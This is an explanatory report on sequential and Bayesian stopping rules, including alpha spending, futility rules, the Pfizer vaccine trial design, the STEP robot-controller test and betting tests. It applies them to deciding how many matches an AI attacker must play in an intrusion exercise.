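At each look, the statistician calculates how much of the budget the function has released since the last one. The statistician then sets the new threshold so that a trial with no real effect would have exactly that probability of crossing a threshold for the first time at this look. The calculation uses only the looks so far, so the organisers do not have to know how many more there will be. An example in the University of Washington notes has 200 expected deaths and looks after 58, 110 and 200. The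 O'Brien–Fleming-type function then gives thresholds of 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97.

The method assumes that the results do not influence the timing of the looks. An organiser who adds a look because a score is promising breaks this assumption. DeMets and Lan report that this usually does little damage. Someone who deliberately picks the worst possible function and timing can double the false positive rate, but with the common functions, even deliberate manipulation raises it no more than an unlucky schedule could.

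### An exact design for 21 matches

Suppose the organisers of the running example have three blocks of seven matches, a false positive rate of 5%, and the power-family function with φ = 2, which lets them spend up to 0.05 × *t*² in total by each look. Because successes come in whole numbers, they choose the lowest count that stays within the budget.

| Look after | Budget so far | Successes needed | First false alarm here, true rate 20% | Success first declared here, true rate 50% |
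|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 matches | 0.56% | 5 | 0.47% | 22.7% |
| 14 matches | 2.22% | 7 | 0.95% | 38.9% |
| 21 matches | 5.00% | 8 | 3.25% | 29.2% |
| Whole series | | | 4.7% | 90.8% |

The false positives come from the same kind of sum as in the peeking example. An attacker with a true rate of 20% wins at least five of the first seven matches 0.47% of the time. To raise a first false alarm at 14 matches, it must have four or fewer successes at the first look and make up the rest in the second block:

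- 4 successes, then at least 3 more: 0.02867 × 0.14803 = 0.00424
- 3 successes, then at least 4 more: 0.11469 × 0.03334 = 0.00382
- 2 successes, then at least 5 more: 0.27525 × 0.00467 = 0.00129
- 1 success or none, then enough to reach 7: 0.00014

These add up to 0.95%. For the last look, the series must still be running after 14 matches and then reach eight successes. Series with six successes after 14 matches contribute 0.0306 × 0.4233 = 0.0129, those with five contribute 0.0851 × 0.1480 = 0.0126, those with four contribute 0.0057, and the rest contribute 0.0013. The total for the last look is 3.25%.

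The whole design has a false positive rate of 4.7%, compared with 4.3% for the fixed design with a threshold of eight in 21. The increase is small because the early thresholds are so strict that most attackers who reach them would have gone on to eight successes. Each threshold is about four successes more than an attacker with a 20% success rate would average (5 − 1.4 = 3.6, 7 − 2.8 = 4.2 and 8 − 4.2 = 3.8). This surplus is nearly constant, as O'Brien and Fleming's method requires.

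Every series plays the first block. If the attacker's true rate is 50%, 77.3% of series continue to the second block and 38.5% to the third, so the average length is

7 × (1 + 0.773 + 0.385) = 15.1 matches.

The fixed design, checked only at the end of each block, would average 18.2 matches. Wald's test, capped at 21 matches, would average 11.5, but organisers must be able to stop after any match, and its power is about three percentage points lower.

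A change of schedule is easy to handle. Suppose a network fault interrupts the second block and the organisers decide to look after 12 matches instead of 14. The budget at that point is 0.05 × (12/21)² = 1.6%. A threshold of six successes would bring the error spent so far to 2.1%, so the threshold has to be seven. They can keep the final threshold at eight, and the false positive rate for the whole series becomes 4.5%.

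### Where textbook thresholds go wrong

The published thresholds for Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's methods assume that the statistic is normally distributed, which is approximately true with thousands of patients but not with seven matches.

Pocock's threshold for three looks at a one-sided 5% rate is 1.992. To apply it, an organiser would subtract the expected number of successes from the observed number and divide by the standard deviation. Four successes in seven matches give (4 − 1.4)/√(7 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 2.46, which is above the threshold. By the same calculation, six successes are required at the second look and eight at the last. These are the same requirements as in the uncorrected peeking example, and their true false positive rate is 7.9%. O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds translate into five, six and eight successes, which lowers the rate to 6.4%, still above the intended 5%.

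The error arises because the distribution is skewed. When only 1.4 successes are expected, the count cannot fall far below that but can rise well above it. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a statistic of 2.46 or more is 0.7%, but the true chance of at least four successes in seven is 3.3%.

For small samples, the University of Washington notes recommend converting the threshold into a probability and comparing it with one calculated for the actual sample size. Pocock's threshold of 1.992 corresponds to 2.32%. Using exact binomial probabilities changes the thresholds to five, seven and nine successes. The false positive rate falls to 2.2%, which is safe, but power falls to 82.6% because much of the 5% error budget goes unused. Adding up the probabilities of all the possible series, as above, is better, and a spreadsheet can do that for 21 matches.

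### Group-sequential testing of AI models

Normal approximations are much safer when the test has thousands of questions. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) used a group-sequential design with Pocock-type spending to score AI models that answer questions about images. They worked with existing answers from 206 models on a public leaderboard. They started with 600 questions, added 100 at a time, and checked after each batch whether a stopping rule applied.

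The number of questions they needed depended on the precision they wanted and how far apart the models were. Estimating one model's score to within 2.5 percentage points took about 20% of the questions, but getting within 1.5 points took about half. When they compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models, they usually saved at least 60% of the questions if the scores differed by more than 2 points. If the difference was below 1.2 points, they typically used the whole benchmark and still reached no conclusion. They also simulated a company that replaces its current model only if a new one is at least 2 points better. Stopping once the new model was clearly that much better, or unlikely to be, took 63% of the questions on average.

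Another of their comparisons is less convincing. The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. But the sequential method could continue to the full benchmark of about 14,400 questions, so part of its advantage comes from using more data. The savings are also hypothetical, since the models had already answered every question.

Arviv and colleagues say that they chose Pocock's method for demonstration, and that their method relies on independent observations and an approximately normal statistic. Their smallest starting sample is nearly 29 times as large as the whole running example. Pocock's high final threshold reduces power, but this matters little when a few hundred extra questions cost almost nothing. The organisers of an intrusion exercise cannot make up for lost power by adding a few hundred matches.

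### When a positive result becomes unlikely

The exact design saves matches only against strong attackers. An attacker with a true rate of 20% rarely reaches a threshold, so its series lasts 20.9 matches on average. A futility rule can shorten such a series.

Evaluators can use conditional power to decide when to stop. After 14 matches with *s* successes, the attacker needs at least 8 − *s* successes in the remaining seven. If its true success rate is 50%, the conditional power is the sum of C(7, *j*)/128 for *j* from 8 − *s* to 7. With two successes so far, it needs six or seven more, and the conditional power is (7 + 1)/128 = 6.3%.

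| Successes after 14 matches | Chance of still reaching 8, true rate 50% | Same, true rate 20% | Share of 50% attackers with this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 22.7% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 3.3% | 6.1% |

The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate. Boards usually assume the effect the trial's planners hoped for, which favors the treatment, and according to the University of Washington notes, boards commonly consider stopping when conditional power falls below 10% to 20%. Bayesian statisticians instead average over all plausible rates, which gives a predictive probability. Boards also use other evidence. A trial of low-dose methotrexate against heart disease stopped in 2018, with 4,786 participants, although its conditional power was 28%. Recent trials of similar drugs had found smaller effects than its planners had hoped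 for, and methotrexate had not reduced the inflammation it was supposed to treat.

Under the 10% to 20% convention, the organisers would stop with two successes in 14 and continue with three. But the last column suggests that they could also stop with three and lose very little power, because an attacker that wins half its matches seldom starts so badly. The next table adds futility rules to the thresholds of five, seven and eight.

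| Also stop for futility at | False positive rate | Power | Average matches at 20% | Average matches at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 4.7% | 90.8% | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| 2 or fewer in 14 | 4.7% | 90.8% | 17.7 | 15.1 |
| 3 or fewer in 14 | 4.5% | 90.3% | 16.0 | 14.9 |
| 0 in 7, or 3 or fewer in 14 | 4.5% | 90.0% | 14.5 | 14.8 |

The rule in the last row saves more than six matches against a weak attacker and reduces power by less than one percentage point. Conditional power alone would not have suggested stopping after seven straight failures, since an attacker with a true success rate of 50% would still have a 39.5% chance of a positive result. But such an attacker loses its first seven matches less than 1% of the time. Organisers should therefore calculate the power of the whole design before choosing a futility rule, rather than rely on a conventional cut-off.

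### Binding and non-binding rules

A futility rule lowers the false positive rate slightly, because it ends some series in which a weak attacker would have recovered by luck. Statisticians can use this reduction to relax the thresholds for success, but the rule is then binding, and the organisers must obey it because the error calculation assumes that they will. If the rule is non-binding, statisticians calculate the false positive rate as if the rule did not exist, so the organisers may ignore it without exceeding the limit on false positives. *Some group sequential trials from industry over the last 30 years* (Anderson, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that regulators prefer non-binding rules.

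Organisers of a short series should also prefer a non-binding rule. In the running example, the strictest futility rule in the table lowers the false positive rate by only about 0.2 points. Even then, lowering any of the three success thresholds by one would push the rate above 6%, so making the rule binding would gain nothing. With a non-binding rule, organisers who learn after 14 matches that the attacker had the wrong tools installed could continue the series, although they would still have to decide what to do about the affected matches.

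### Simon's two-stage design

Cancer researchers often use a simpler plan that stops early only for failure. Richard Simon, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, published it in 1989 for small trials that give every patient the same new drug. Researchers treat a first group and stop if too few patients respond. Otherwise they treat a second group and compare the total responses from both groups with a final threshold. Simon's "optimal" version minimises the average number of patients when the drug does not work, and his "minimax" version minimises the maximum number of patients. He left out early stopping for success because patients lose nothing when a trial of a working drug continues, and researchers get a better estimate of its effect.

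In the running example, suppose the organisers keep the limit of 21 matches and the final threshold of eight, and require 90% power. Of the two-stage plans that meet these conditions, the one that uses the fewest matches on average against an attacker with a 20% win rate has one interim look, after 12 matches, and stops if the attacker has won two or fewer. Its false positive rate is 4.2% and its power is 90.1%. It averages 16.0 matches against an attacker with a 20% win rate and 20.8 against one with a 50% win rate.

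A group-sequential design that stops with three or fewer successes in 14 does as well against the weak attacker and saves six matches against the strong one. Simon's plan makes sense if the organisers want a good estimate for every attacker that looks dangerous. It also has just one decision point, so they can book the first 12 matches firmly and the other nine provisionally.

### A futility stop in a safety test

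When a drug trial stops for futility, doctors usually carry on without the drug. But if organisers stop an intrusion exercise because the attacker is unlikely to pass the threshold, a developer may take this as permission to release the model. As with the fixed design, a low score does not show that the attacker is harmless.

Suppose a series ends with three successes in 14 matches. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the attacker's true success rate is 47%, so the organisers cannot conclude that the rate is below 20%. An attacker with a true rate of 35% would score three or fewer in 14 about 22% of the time. Playing on to 21 matches would not help much, since five successes in 21 would still give an upper bound of about 44%. The problem is mainly that the series is short, but describing the exercise as "stopped early for futility" makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

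Medical researchers sometimes leave out futility rules for similar reasons. The University of Washington notes describe testosterone trials that had none, because older men were already using the product and doctors needed full safety data. In the Women's Health Initiative trials of hormone therapy, the board was convinced by May 2001 that neither trial would show a benefit for the heart. It let both continue, because millions of women took these hormones and only a clear result would change what doctors did. One trial stopped in 2002, after showing that the risks outweighed the benefits.

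Organisers who want to claim that a model is safe enough need to test that claim directly. They could take a true rate of 50% or higher as the null hypothesis and declare the rate lower if the attacker wins at most six of 21 matches. An attacker with a 50% rate would pass this test 3.9% of the time, and one with a 20% rate would pass it 89.1% of the time. A pass would show only that the rate is below 50%, which may be far too high for a network that matters. Showing that the rate is below 20% would take at least 14 straight losses by the attacker, since 0.8¹³ is 5.5% and 0.8¹⁴ is 4.4%, and the series would have to be longer if the attacker won even once.

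## The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine trial: Bayesian stopping rules and their error rates

Bayesian statistics gives the probability that an attacker's success rate is above 20%, so organisers could end a series as soon as they are, say, 95% sure. The designs described so far instead limit how often organisers would wrongly conclude that the rate is above 20% when it is exactly 20%. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech used a Bayesian stopping rule to test their Covid-19 vaccine on about 44,000 people. They required much more than 95% certainty, because a Bayesian rule with a low threshold can produce false positives very often.

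### How the trial counted infections

Half the participants received the vaccine and half a placebo. The companies then waited for people to catch Covid-19. Each infection resembles a match with two possible results, because it occurs either in the vaccine group or in the placebo group. If the vaccine reduces the risk of infection by a fraction VE (its efficacy), the chance that an infection occurs in the vaccine group is

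θ = (1 − VE)/(2 − VE).

A useless vaccine gives θ = 50%. An efficacy of 30%, the minimum the trial had to rule out, gives 0.7/1.7 = 41.2%.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analysts assume about θ before the data arrive. The trial used a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* and mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). This distribution is convenient for pass/fail data because updating it takes only addition. After *v* infections in the vaccine group and *c* in the placebo group, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is beta(*a* + *v*, *b* + *c*).

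The trial's prior was beta(0.700102, 1). Senn (2021) gives its mean as 0.4118 and its variance as about 1/11. The first parameter is so specific because it sets the mean to the value of θ at an efficacy of 30%. The prior gives a 54% chance that efficacy is above 30%, which is very unlikely to be what the companies believed about their vaccine. It also carries less weight than data from two infections, so the trial data soon outweigh it.

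### Five planned looks, two actual ones

The original plan, in Pfizer's protocol for the trial, had four interim looks and a final analysis. The trial would succeed if the posterior probability of an efficacy above 30% exceeded 99.5% at an interim look or 98.6% at the end. It could stop for futility at the first three looks if the chance of eventual success fell below 5%. These rules translate into counts:

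| Total infections | Success if the vaccine group has at most | Futility if it has at least |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 15 |
| 62 | 15 | 26 |
| 92 | 25 | 35 |
| 120 | 35 | no rule |
| 164 | 53 | final analysis |

According to the study plan quoted in *A look at Biontech/Pfizer's Bayesian analysis of their Covid-19 vaccine trial* (2020), the companies calibrated the thresholds to keep the overall false positive rate at 2.5%, the usual limit for drug trials.

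After talks with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the companies dropped the planned look at 32 infections and decided to wait for at least 62. By the time the talks ended, there were 94. On 9 November 2020 the companies announced an efficacy above 90%, which means that at most eight of the 94 infections were in the vaccine group. The vaccine would still have passed with 26. Skipping a look cannot raise the false positive rate, provided that the people who decide to skip it do not know the results so far.

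The trial continued to its final analysis anyway, nine days later, with 170 infections. Polack and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that eight were in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The estimated efficacy was 95.0%, with a 95% credible interval (a range that contains the true value with 95% posterior probability) from 90.3% to 97.6%.

### Why one win can look like 96% certainty

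Suppose the organisers of the running example know nothing about the attacker and choose a uniform prior, beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the attacker wins its first match, the posterior becomes beta(2, 1), and the probability that the success rate is above 20% is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. A rule that stops once this probability reaches 95% would end the series after that one match.

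Much of this certainty comes from the prior. It puts 80% of its probability on rates above 20%, so the odds are 4 to 1 before the first match. Averaged over the prior, attackers above 20% win their first match 60% of the time and attackers below 20% win it 10% of the time, so a win multiplies the odds by six, to 24 to 1.

An attacker whose true rate is exactly 20% wins its first match 20% of the time, so the rule's false positive rate is at least 20%. If the organisers check after every match up to the 21st, the false positive rate rises to 32.6%. With no limit on the number of matches, they would eventually declare every such attacker to be above 20%.

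With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the attacker's win rate is 20% or lower, after *k* wins in *n* matches, equals the chance that an attacker with a 20% rate wins at least *k* + 1 of *n* + 1 matches. This is the p-value the ordinary test would give if the attacker had played one more match and won it.

The same prior does no harm in a large trial. *The Stroke Hyperglycemia Insulin Network Effort (SHINE) trial* describes a stroke study that used this prior and compares the prior to two patients' worth of information, which is under 1% of the total when each group has at least 250 patients. After one match, however, the prior counts for twice as much as the data.

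### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to require a minimum number of matches. If the organisers keep the uniform prior and the 95% threshold but do not check the results until the seventh match, the false positive rate falls from 32.6% to 16.0%, which is still three times the limit.

They can also start from a sceptical prior. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) mentions this option for adaptive designs, because scepticism offsets lucky early results. A beta(2, 8) prior has a mean of 20% and carries as much weight as ten earlier matches in which the attacker won two. The earliest possible stop then comes after four wins in four matches, which give a posterior probability of 97%. With checks after every match, the false positive rate is 5.04%, just above the limit. A threshold of 95.1% lowers it to 4.5%.

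The third repair is to raise the threshold, as Pfizer did. Suppose the organisers keep the uniform prior, look after 7, 14 and 21 matches, and require a posterior probability of 99.5% at the first two looks and 95% at the last. They then need five, seven and eight successes, respectively. The alpha-spending design required the same counts at the same looks, so the error rates are the same.

| Prior and threshold | When the organisers look | False positive rate | Power | Average matches at 50% |
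|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 95% | every match | 32.6% | 97.1% | 4.7 |
| Uniform, 95% | every match from the 7th | 16.0% | 95.9% | 9.4 |
| Uniform, 95% | after 7, 14 and 21 | 7.9% | 92.3% | 11.9 |
| Uniform, 99.5% | every match | 3.8% | 80.8% | 11.6 |
| Sceptical, 95% | every match | 5.0% | 88.6% | 11.7 |
| Uniform, 99.5%, then 95% at the end | after 7, 14 and 21 | 4.7% | 90.8% | 15.1 |

The sceptical prior does about as well as Wald's test with a maximum of 21 matches. This is unsurprising because every rule in the table is equivalent to a list of how many successes are needed after each match, and changing either the prior or the threshold changes that list. Organisers who care only about error rates can choose whichever method is easier to explain.

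### Calibrating by simulation

A spreadsheet is enough for 21 identical matches, but more complicated designs need simulation. To calibrate a rule, the organisers:

1. choose a prior, a schedule of looks and a trial threshold;
2. have a computer generate a large number of series in which the attacker's true rate is 20%;
3. apply the rule to each series and count how many end in a positive result;
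4. raise the threshold if that share is above 5%, and repeat;
5. generate new series at a true rate of 50% to estimate the power.

With 1,000 simulated series, an estimated false positive rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which is too large to tell 4.5% from 5.5%. With 100,000 series, the standard error is 0.07 points.

Simulation can only test the assumptions someone puts into it. If the organisers expect defenders to improve during the series, they can simulate a falling success rate, but they have to guess how fast it falls.

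Designers also choose the permitted error rate. *The WIRE study* describes a cancer trial with a plan close to the running example. The trial gives a single drug to at most 12 patients and stops early for success if the posterior probability of a response rate above 20% exceeds 98%. Its planners calibrated the final test to a false positive rate of 20% for single drugs and 10% for combinations. These rates are high, but the trial only screens drugs for further study. With its beta(0.3, 0.7) prior, two responses in the first two patients would give a posterior probability of 98.5%, enough to pass the threshold. The plan therefore relies on checking the results only at predefined points. Organisers who use a short series to pick attackers for a longer one could accept a similar error rate, as long as they do not publish the result as a finding about the attacker.

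### Predictive probability

Pfizer's futility rule used the predictive probability of success, which is the chance of a positive final result given the data so far. Conditional power is that chance calculated for one assumed success rate. Predictive probability averages conditional power over the posterior, so rates that fit the data better get more weight.

With a uniform prior and *s* successes in *n* matches, the chance of exactly *j* successes in the next *m* is

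C(*s* + *j*, *j*) × C(*n* − *s* + *m* − *j*, *m* − *j*) / C(*n* + *m* + 1, *m*).

Suppose the attacker has won three of 14 matches and needs eight of 21. It must win at least five of the remaining seven. The denominator is C(22, 7) = 170,544, and the numerators are:

- five more wins: 56 × 78 = 4,368
- six more: 84 × 12 = 1,008
- seven more: 120 × 1 = 120

The total is 5,496/170,544, or 3.2%. Conditional power at an assumed rate of 50% is 22.7%, about seven times as high, because it leaves out the evidence that the attacker is weaker than that rate implies.

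| Successes after 14 matches | Predictive probability of reaching 8 | Conditional power at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 22.7% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 51.0% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 83.9% | 93.8% |

With Pfizer's 5% cut-off for predictive probability, the organisers would stop after 14 matches if the attacker had three successes or fewer. After seven matches, they would stop with no successes (0.9%) and continue with one (9.5%). These rules, combined with the thresholds of five, seven and eight, make up the design that averaged 14.5 matches against a weak attacker and kept 90.0% power. Predictive probability is the better guide in this example, because the usual 10% to 20% cut-offs for conditional power would not have triggered either stop.

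A trial can also use the predictive probability to stop for success. *Outcomes from a mechanistic biomarker multi-arm and randomised study of liposomal MTP-PE* describes an 18-patient bone cancer design with one interim analysis after seven patients. The trial would stop if the predictive probability was below 10% or above 90%. In an intrusion exercise, the upper limit would need the same calibration as any other rule for declaring success early.

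### Does optional stopping matter to a Bayesian?

Many Bayesians hold that the reason for stopping a trial does not affect what the data mean. They rely on the likelihood principle, under which all the evidence about an unknown rate is in the likelihood, the probability of the observed data at each possible value of that rate.

Suppose two organisers each see an attacker succeed four times and fail three times, with a failure in the last match. One had planned seven matches, and the other had planned to play until the attacker's third failure. If *p* is the attacker's success rate, the likelihood is proportional to *p*⁴(1 − *p*)³ in both cases, so a uniform prior gives both organisers a 99.0% posterior probability that *p* is above 20%. Their p-values differ, because an attacker with a 20% success rate succeeds at least four times in seven matches 3.3% of the time, but succeeds four times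 before its third failure only 1.7% of the time. Believers in the likelihood principle find it absurd that an organiser's private plan should change the strength of the evidence from identical results.

*Adaptive treatment allocation and selection in multi-arm clinical trials* applies the principle to vaccine trials. It argues that researchers could monitor the posterior openly and stop whenever it passes a target, rather than only at a few planned interim analyses.

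Jeffrey Rouder defended this view in *Optional stopping: No problem for Bayesians* (2014), after simulations by Yu and colleagues and by Sanborn and Hills had cast doubt on it. He generated data from a null hypothesis and an alternative, stopped when the evidence was strong enough, and then examined the results that had ended with the same posterior odds. Even with optional stopping, the odds matched how often each hypothesis had produced those results, so at odds of 10 to 1, about ten times as many had come from the favoured hypothesis.

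The running example illustrates this guarantee. Suppose 1,000 attackers have true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. On average, 500 win their first match and are declared dangerous, and 20 of those have a rate of 20% or lower. So 96% of the attackers declared dangerous really are above the 20% threshold, which matches the posterior probability. The 20% false positive rate is also correct, because it is the chance that an attacker whose rate is exactly 20% would be declared dangerous.

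Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald replied in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2021) that Rouder's result depends on drawing the truth from the analyst's prior. Researchers often use a default prior that nobody believes. Suppose 90% of the attackers tested have a true win rate of 10% and the rest have a win rate of 60%. In 1,000 first matches, the weak attackers would win 90 and the strong ones 60. The rule would still give 96% certainty, but 90 of its 150 declarations, or 60%, would be wrong.

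This seems the stronger objection for intrusion exercises. Few organisers have tested enough attackers against defending teams to know how success rates are distributed, and next year's models will differ from this year's. Organisers can look at the results as often as they like if they have a well-founded prior and want to know what to believe about the attacker being tested, but they have to account for every look if they need to promise an outsider that the test will seldom pass a weak attacker. Adding looks without changing the threshold can never lower the false positive rate and usually raises it. *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses* examines this in simulations of a lung-injury trial with 1,334 patients and up to ten looks.

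Some Bayesian measures satisfy both sides. Organisers could modify Wald's ratio by replacing the probability of the results at 50% with their average probability over all rates from 20% to 100%, and stop when the ratio reaches 20. The argument for Wald's upper bound still applies, so an attacker at or below 20% reaches that ratio at most 5% of the time, however often the organisers look. One win gives a ratio of 3, two straight wins give 10.3, and three give 39. The ratio is also a Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the prior odds. It uses a rate of exactly 20% for comparison, while the faulty 95% rule uses an average over all lower rates, including those at which an attacker almost never wins.

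### What regulators ask

The FDA's 2026 draft guidance accepts both ways of reading a posterior, in different circumstances. Sponsors can choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false positive rate, usually 2.5% one-sided. This may suit adaptive designs and priors that contain little information, like those of the vaccine trial. If the prior accurately summarises earlier evidence, sponsors can read the posterior directly. A 98% posterior probability that the drug works then means a 2% chance that it does not, and the sponsor and the agency decide whether that is small enough. Sponsors can also set the threshold by weighing the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one.

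If a trial does not control the usual false positive rate, the sponsor still has to simulate it under several plausible priors, including pessimistic ones, and report how many of the positive conclusions are correct. The FDA warns that the choice of prior matters more when the sample is small or an early look makes it effectively small. Most live exercises fit this description. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, says the main message to drug companies is that they must justify these designs, with explicit success criteria, well-chosen priors and an evaluation of the design's performance before the trial.

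The international guideline is more cautious. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is the US edition of a draft by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common rules. It asks sponsors to fix the number and timing of the looks and the expected stopping rule before the trial. They must also justify using an adaptive design, control the false positive rate, and check that early stopping does not distort the estimated effect. The draft recommends non-binding futility rules and suggests at least 100,000 simulated trials per scenario when the false positive rate is estimated by simulation.

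A footnote in the draft describes its Bayesian section as "not fully harmonized". Under the draft, the chance of a false positive should be controlled even when a trial borrows outside information through its prior. The draft also recommends that the sponsor simulate what happens if the new data conflict with the prior, and analyse the new data without borrowing.

Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports drug companies' complaint that the draft seems to require more justification for adaptive designs than for fixed ones. The council did not finalise E20 at its June 2026 meeting, and Swissmedic's notice *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* lists the next meeting for 17 and 18 November 2026. The FDA has signalled some flexibility about the 2.5% limit in a June draft that discusses results with p-values above it, according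 to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026).

These documents cover drugs, so organisers of intrusion exercises do not have to follow them. The advice on borrowing is still useful, because organisers may be tempted to build a prior from unattended runs. Adding GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 wins on Zero Energy to a uniform prior gives beta(13, 1), which puts the probability that the model succeeds in more than 20% of defended matches above 99.9999% before the first match. If the model then lost all 21 matches, the probability would still be about 99%. Without the borrowed runs, it would be below 1%. Publishing both figures would show readers that the conclusion came entirely from runs on an undefended network.

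## Comparing two robot controllers with few physical trials

Organisers may care more about which of two attackers is stronger, or whether a new tool makes an attacker more dangerous, than about whether an attacker beats a threshold. Robotics researchers face the same kind of question when they test whether a newly trained controller, the program that decides how a robot moves, beats the old one. Each trial is slow because someone has to put objects such as a towel or a mug back in place, and the result is usually a success or a failure. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the feasible number at about 10 to 60 trials per setting. Its sequential test, STEP, is the closest tested parallel to a live intrusion exercise, although the robot trials have no defender.

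### The problem of an unknown shared success rate

The null hypothesis in the running example has a fixed boundary of 20%. When researchers compare two controllers, the null hypothesis is that the new one is no better than the old one, which doesn't specify either one's success rate. If they are equally good, their shared success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, and luck produces bigger leads at some rates than at others.

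Suppose each controller gets ten trials. If both have a 50% success rate, the new one leads by three or more successes in 13% of comparisons. If both have a 5% success rate, this happens in 0.7% of comparisons. A lead of three is therefore much stronger evidence that the new controller is better when success rates are near 5% than when they are near 50%. The researchers do not know the true rates, so their test has to keep the false positive rate below α for every success rate the two controllers could share.

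### How STEP chooses its stopping scores

The researchers first choose α and the maximum number of trials for each controller. They then run the trials in pairs, one per controller. STEP needs only the number of pairs so far and the number of successes for each controller. Before the first trial, a computer works through the pairs in order:

1. It releases an equal share of α. With α = 5% and at most 50 pairs, each pair adds 0.1 percentage points to the budget.
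2. It takes about 100 possible shared success rates and calculates, for each one, the chance of arriving at every possible score without having stopped earlier.
3. It selects as many scores as it can at which to declare the new controller better, while keeping the false positive rate so far within the budget at all of those shared rates.
4. It removes the series that have stopped and moves on to the next pair.

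The third step is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Scores that rarely occur by chance use little of the budget, so the program tends to select them as stopping points. At a borderline score, it can also prescribe stopping with a certain probability, which uses budget that would otherwise be left over. The same calculation with the controllers swapped gives the scores at which to declare the old controller better.

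This is alpha spending with a look after every pair, and the equal shares correspond to the power family with φ = 1. Its new feature is that it protects against all shared rates at once. Snyder and colleagues chose equal shares as a reasonable default and say that a different schedule might do better.

### Results in simulation and on real robots

They compared STEP with two other sequential tests. One, by Tze Leung Lai, also uses a known maximum number of trials but assumes that average scores are normally distributed. The other, by Rosanne Turner and Peter Grünwald, is a betting test with no maximum. As a benchmark, they added Wald's test and gave it the true success rates, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. They also ran Barnard's test repeatedly as the results came in, although it is a standard test for comparing two success rates after a fixed number of trials.

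The simulations covered 45 pairs of success rates between 5% and 95%, with gaps of at least 10 percentage points. For each pair, they included 5,000 series of up to 500 trials per controller, plus 400 series in which the controllers were equally good. The repeated Barnard test exceeded its 5% error limit, for the same reason that peeking does in the running example, while the three sequential tests stayed within it. With only 400 series, an estimated error rate of 5% has a standard error of 1.1 points, so this check would detect a serious violation but could miss a small one. A second set of simulations, with at most 100 trials, divided the 5% among all the looks. This kept Barnard's test within the limit but reduced its power so much that it could not compete with the sequential tests.

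They then applied the tests to trials with real and simulated robots. The table shows how many trials per controller each test needed. The maximum was 50 for the first two tasks, 100 for the carrot tasks and 500 for the simulated tasks.

| Task | Success rates | Betting test | Lai's test | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Clean up a spill | 28% and 80% | 7 | 8 | 8 |
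| Put a carrot on a plate, two sets of scenes | 59% and 68% | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Put a carrot on a plate, two controllers | 68% and 76% | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Put a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 33 | 36 | 36 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 192 | 125 | 131 |
| Stack cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 329 | 417 | 225 |

In the spill task and the first carrot task, the two success rates come from one controller in two kinds of scene. The three simulated tasks compare the same two controllers, with α = 1% for each task. STEP needed 392 trials per controller in total, compared with 554 for the betting test and 578 for Lai's. The paper's headline saving of 32% is relative to Lai's test.

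That figure comes from a single ordering of the results. When the researchers generated 400 new series per task from the observed success rates, STEP averaged 499 trials, the betting test 606 and Lai's test 672. STEP's advantage falls to 18% fewer trials than the betting test and 26% fewer than Lai's.

Most of the advantage comes from close comparisons, which would take too many trials to settle in a live exercise anyway. For a large gap like the one in the spill task, the three tests are about equally fast. For the carrot tasks, the researchers estimated that even Wald's test with the true rates supplied would need about 500 trials per controller for an 80% chance of a decision.

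STEP also takes more trials to stop as its maximum grows, because each pair receives a smaller share of the budget. In the regenerated towel series, it averaged 19 trials with a maximum of 50 and 28 with a maximum of 500. The betting test averaged 21 in both cases.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

A betting test treats the null hypothesis as a bookmaker's claim. In the running example, the claim is that the attacker wins at most 20% of its matches, so fair odds on a win are 4 to 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets 37.5% of their current wealth on the attacker before each match. A win multiplies that wealth by 1 + 4 × 0.375 = 2.5, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − 0.375 = 0.625.

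These are the same multipliers as in Wald's test, so the gambler's wealth equals Wald's likelihood ratio. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) recounts a proof that betting with the likelihood ratio makes wealth grow fastest in the long run if the alternative is true. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that the "e" in "e-value" stands for both evidence and expectation, the latter because an e-value's defining property is an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

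The French mathematician Jean Ville published the inequality behind these tests in 1939. If a gambler starts with 1, never goes into debt and cannot expect to gain from any bet, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α = 5%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If a gambler who stops on reaching 20 got there more than 5% of the time, their expected wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible when no bet has a positive expected gain.

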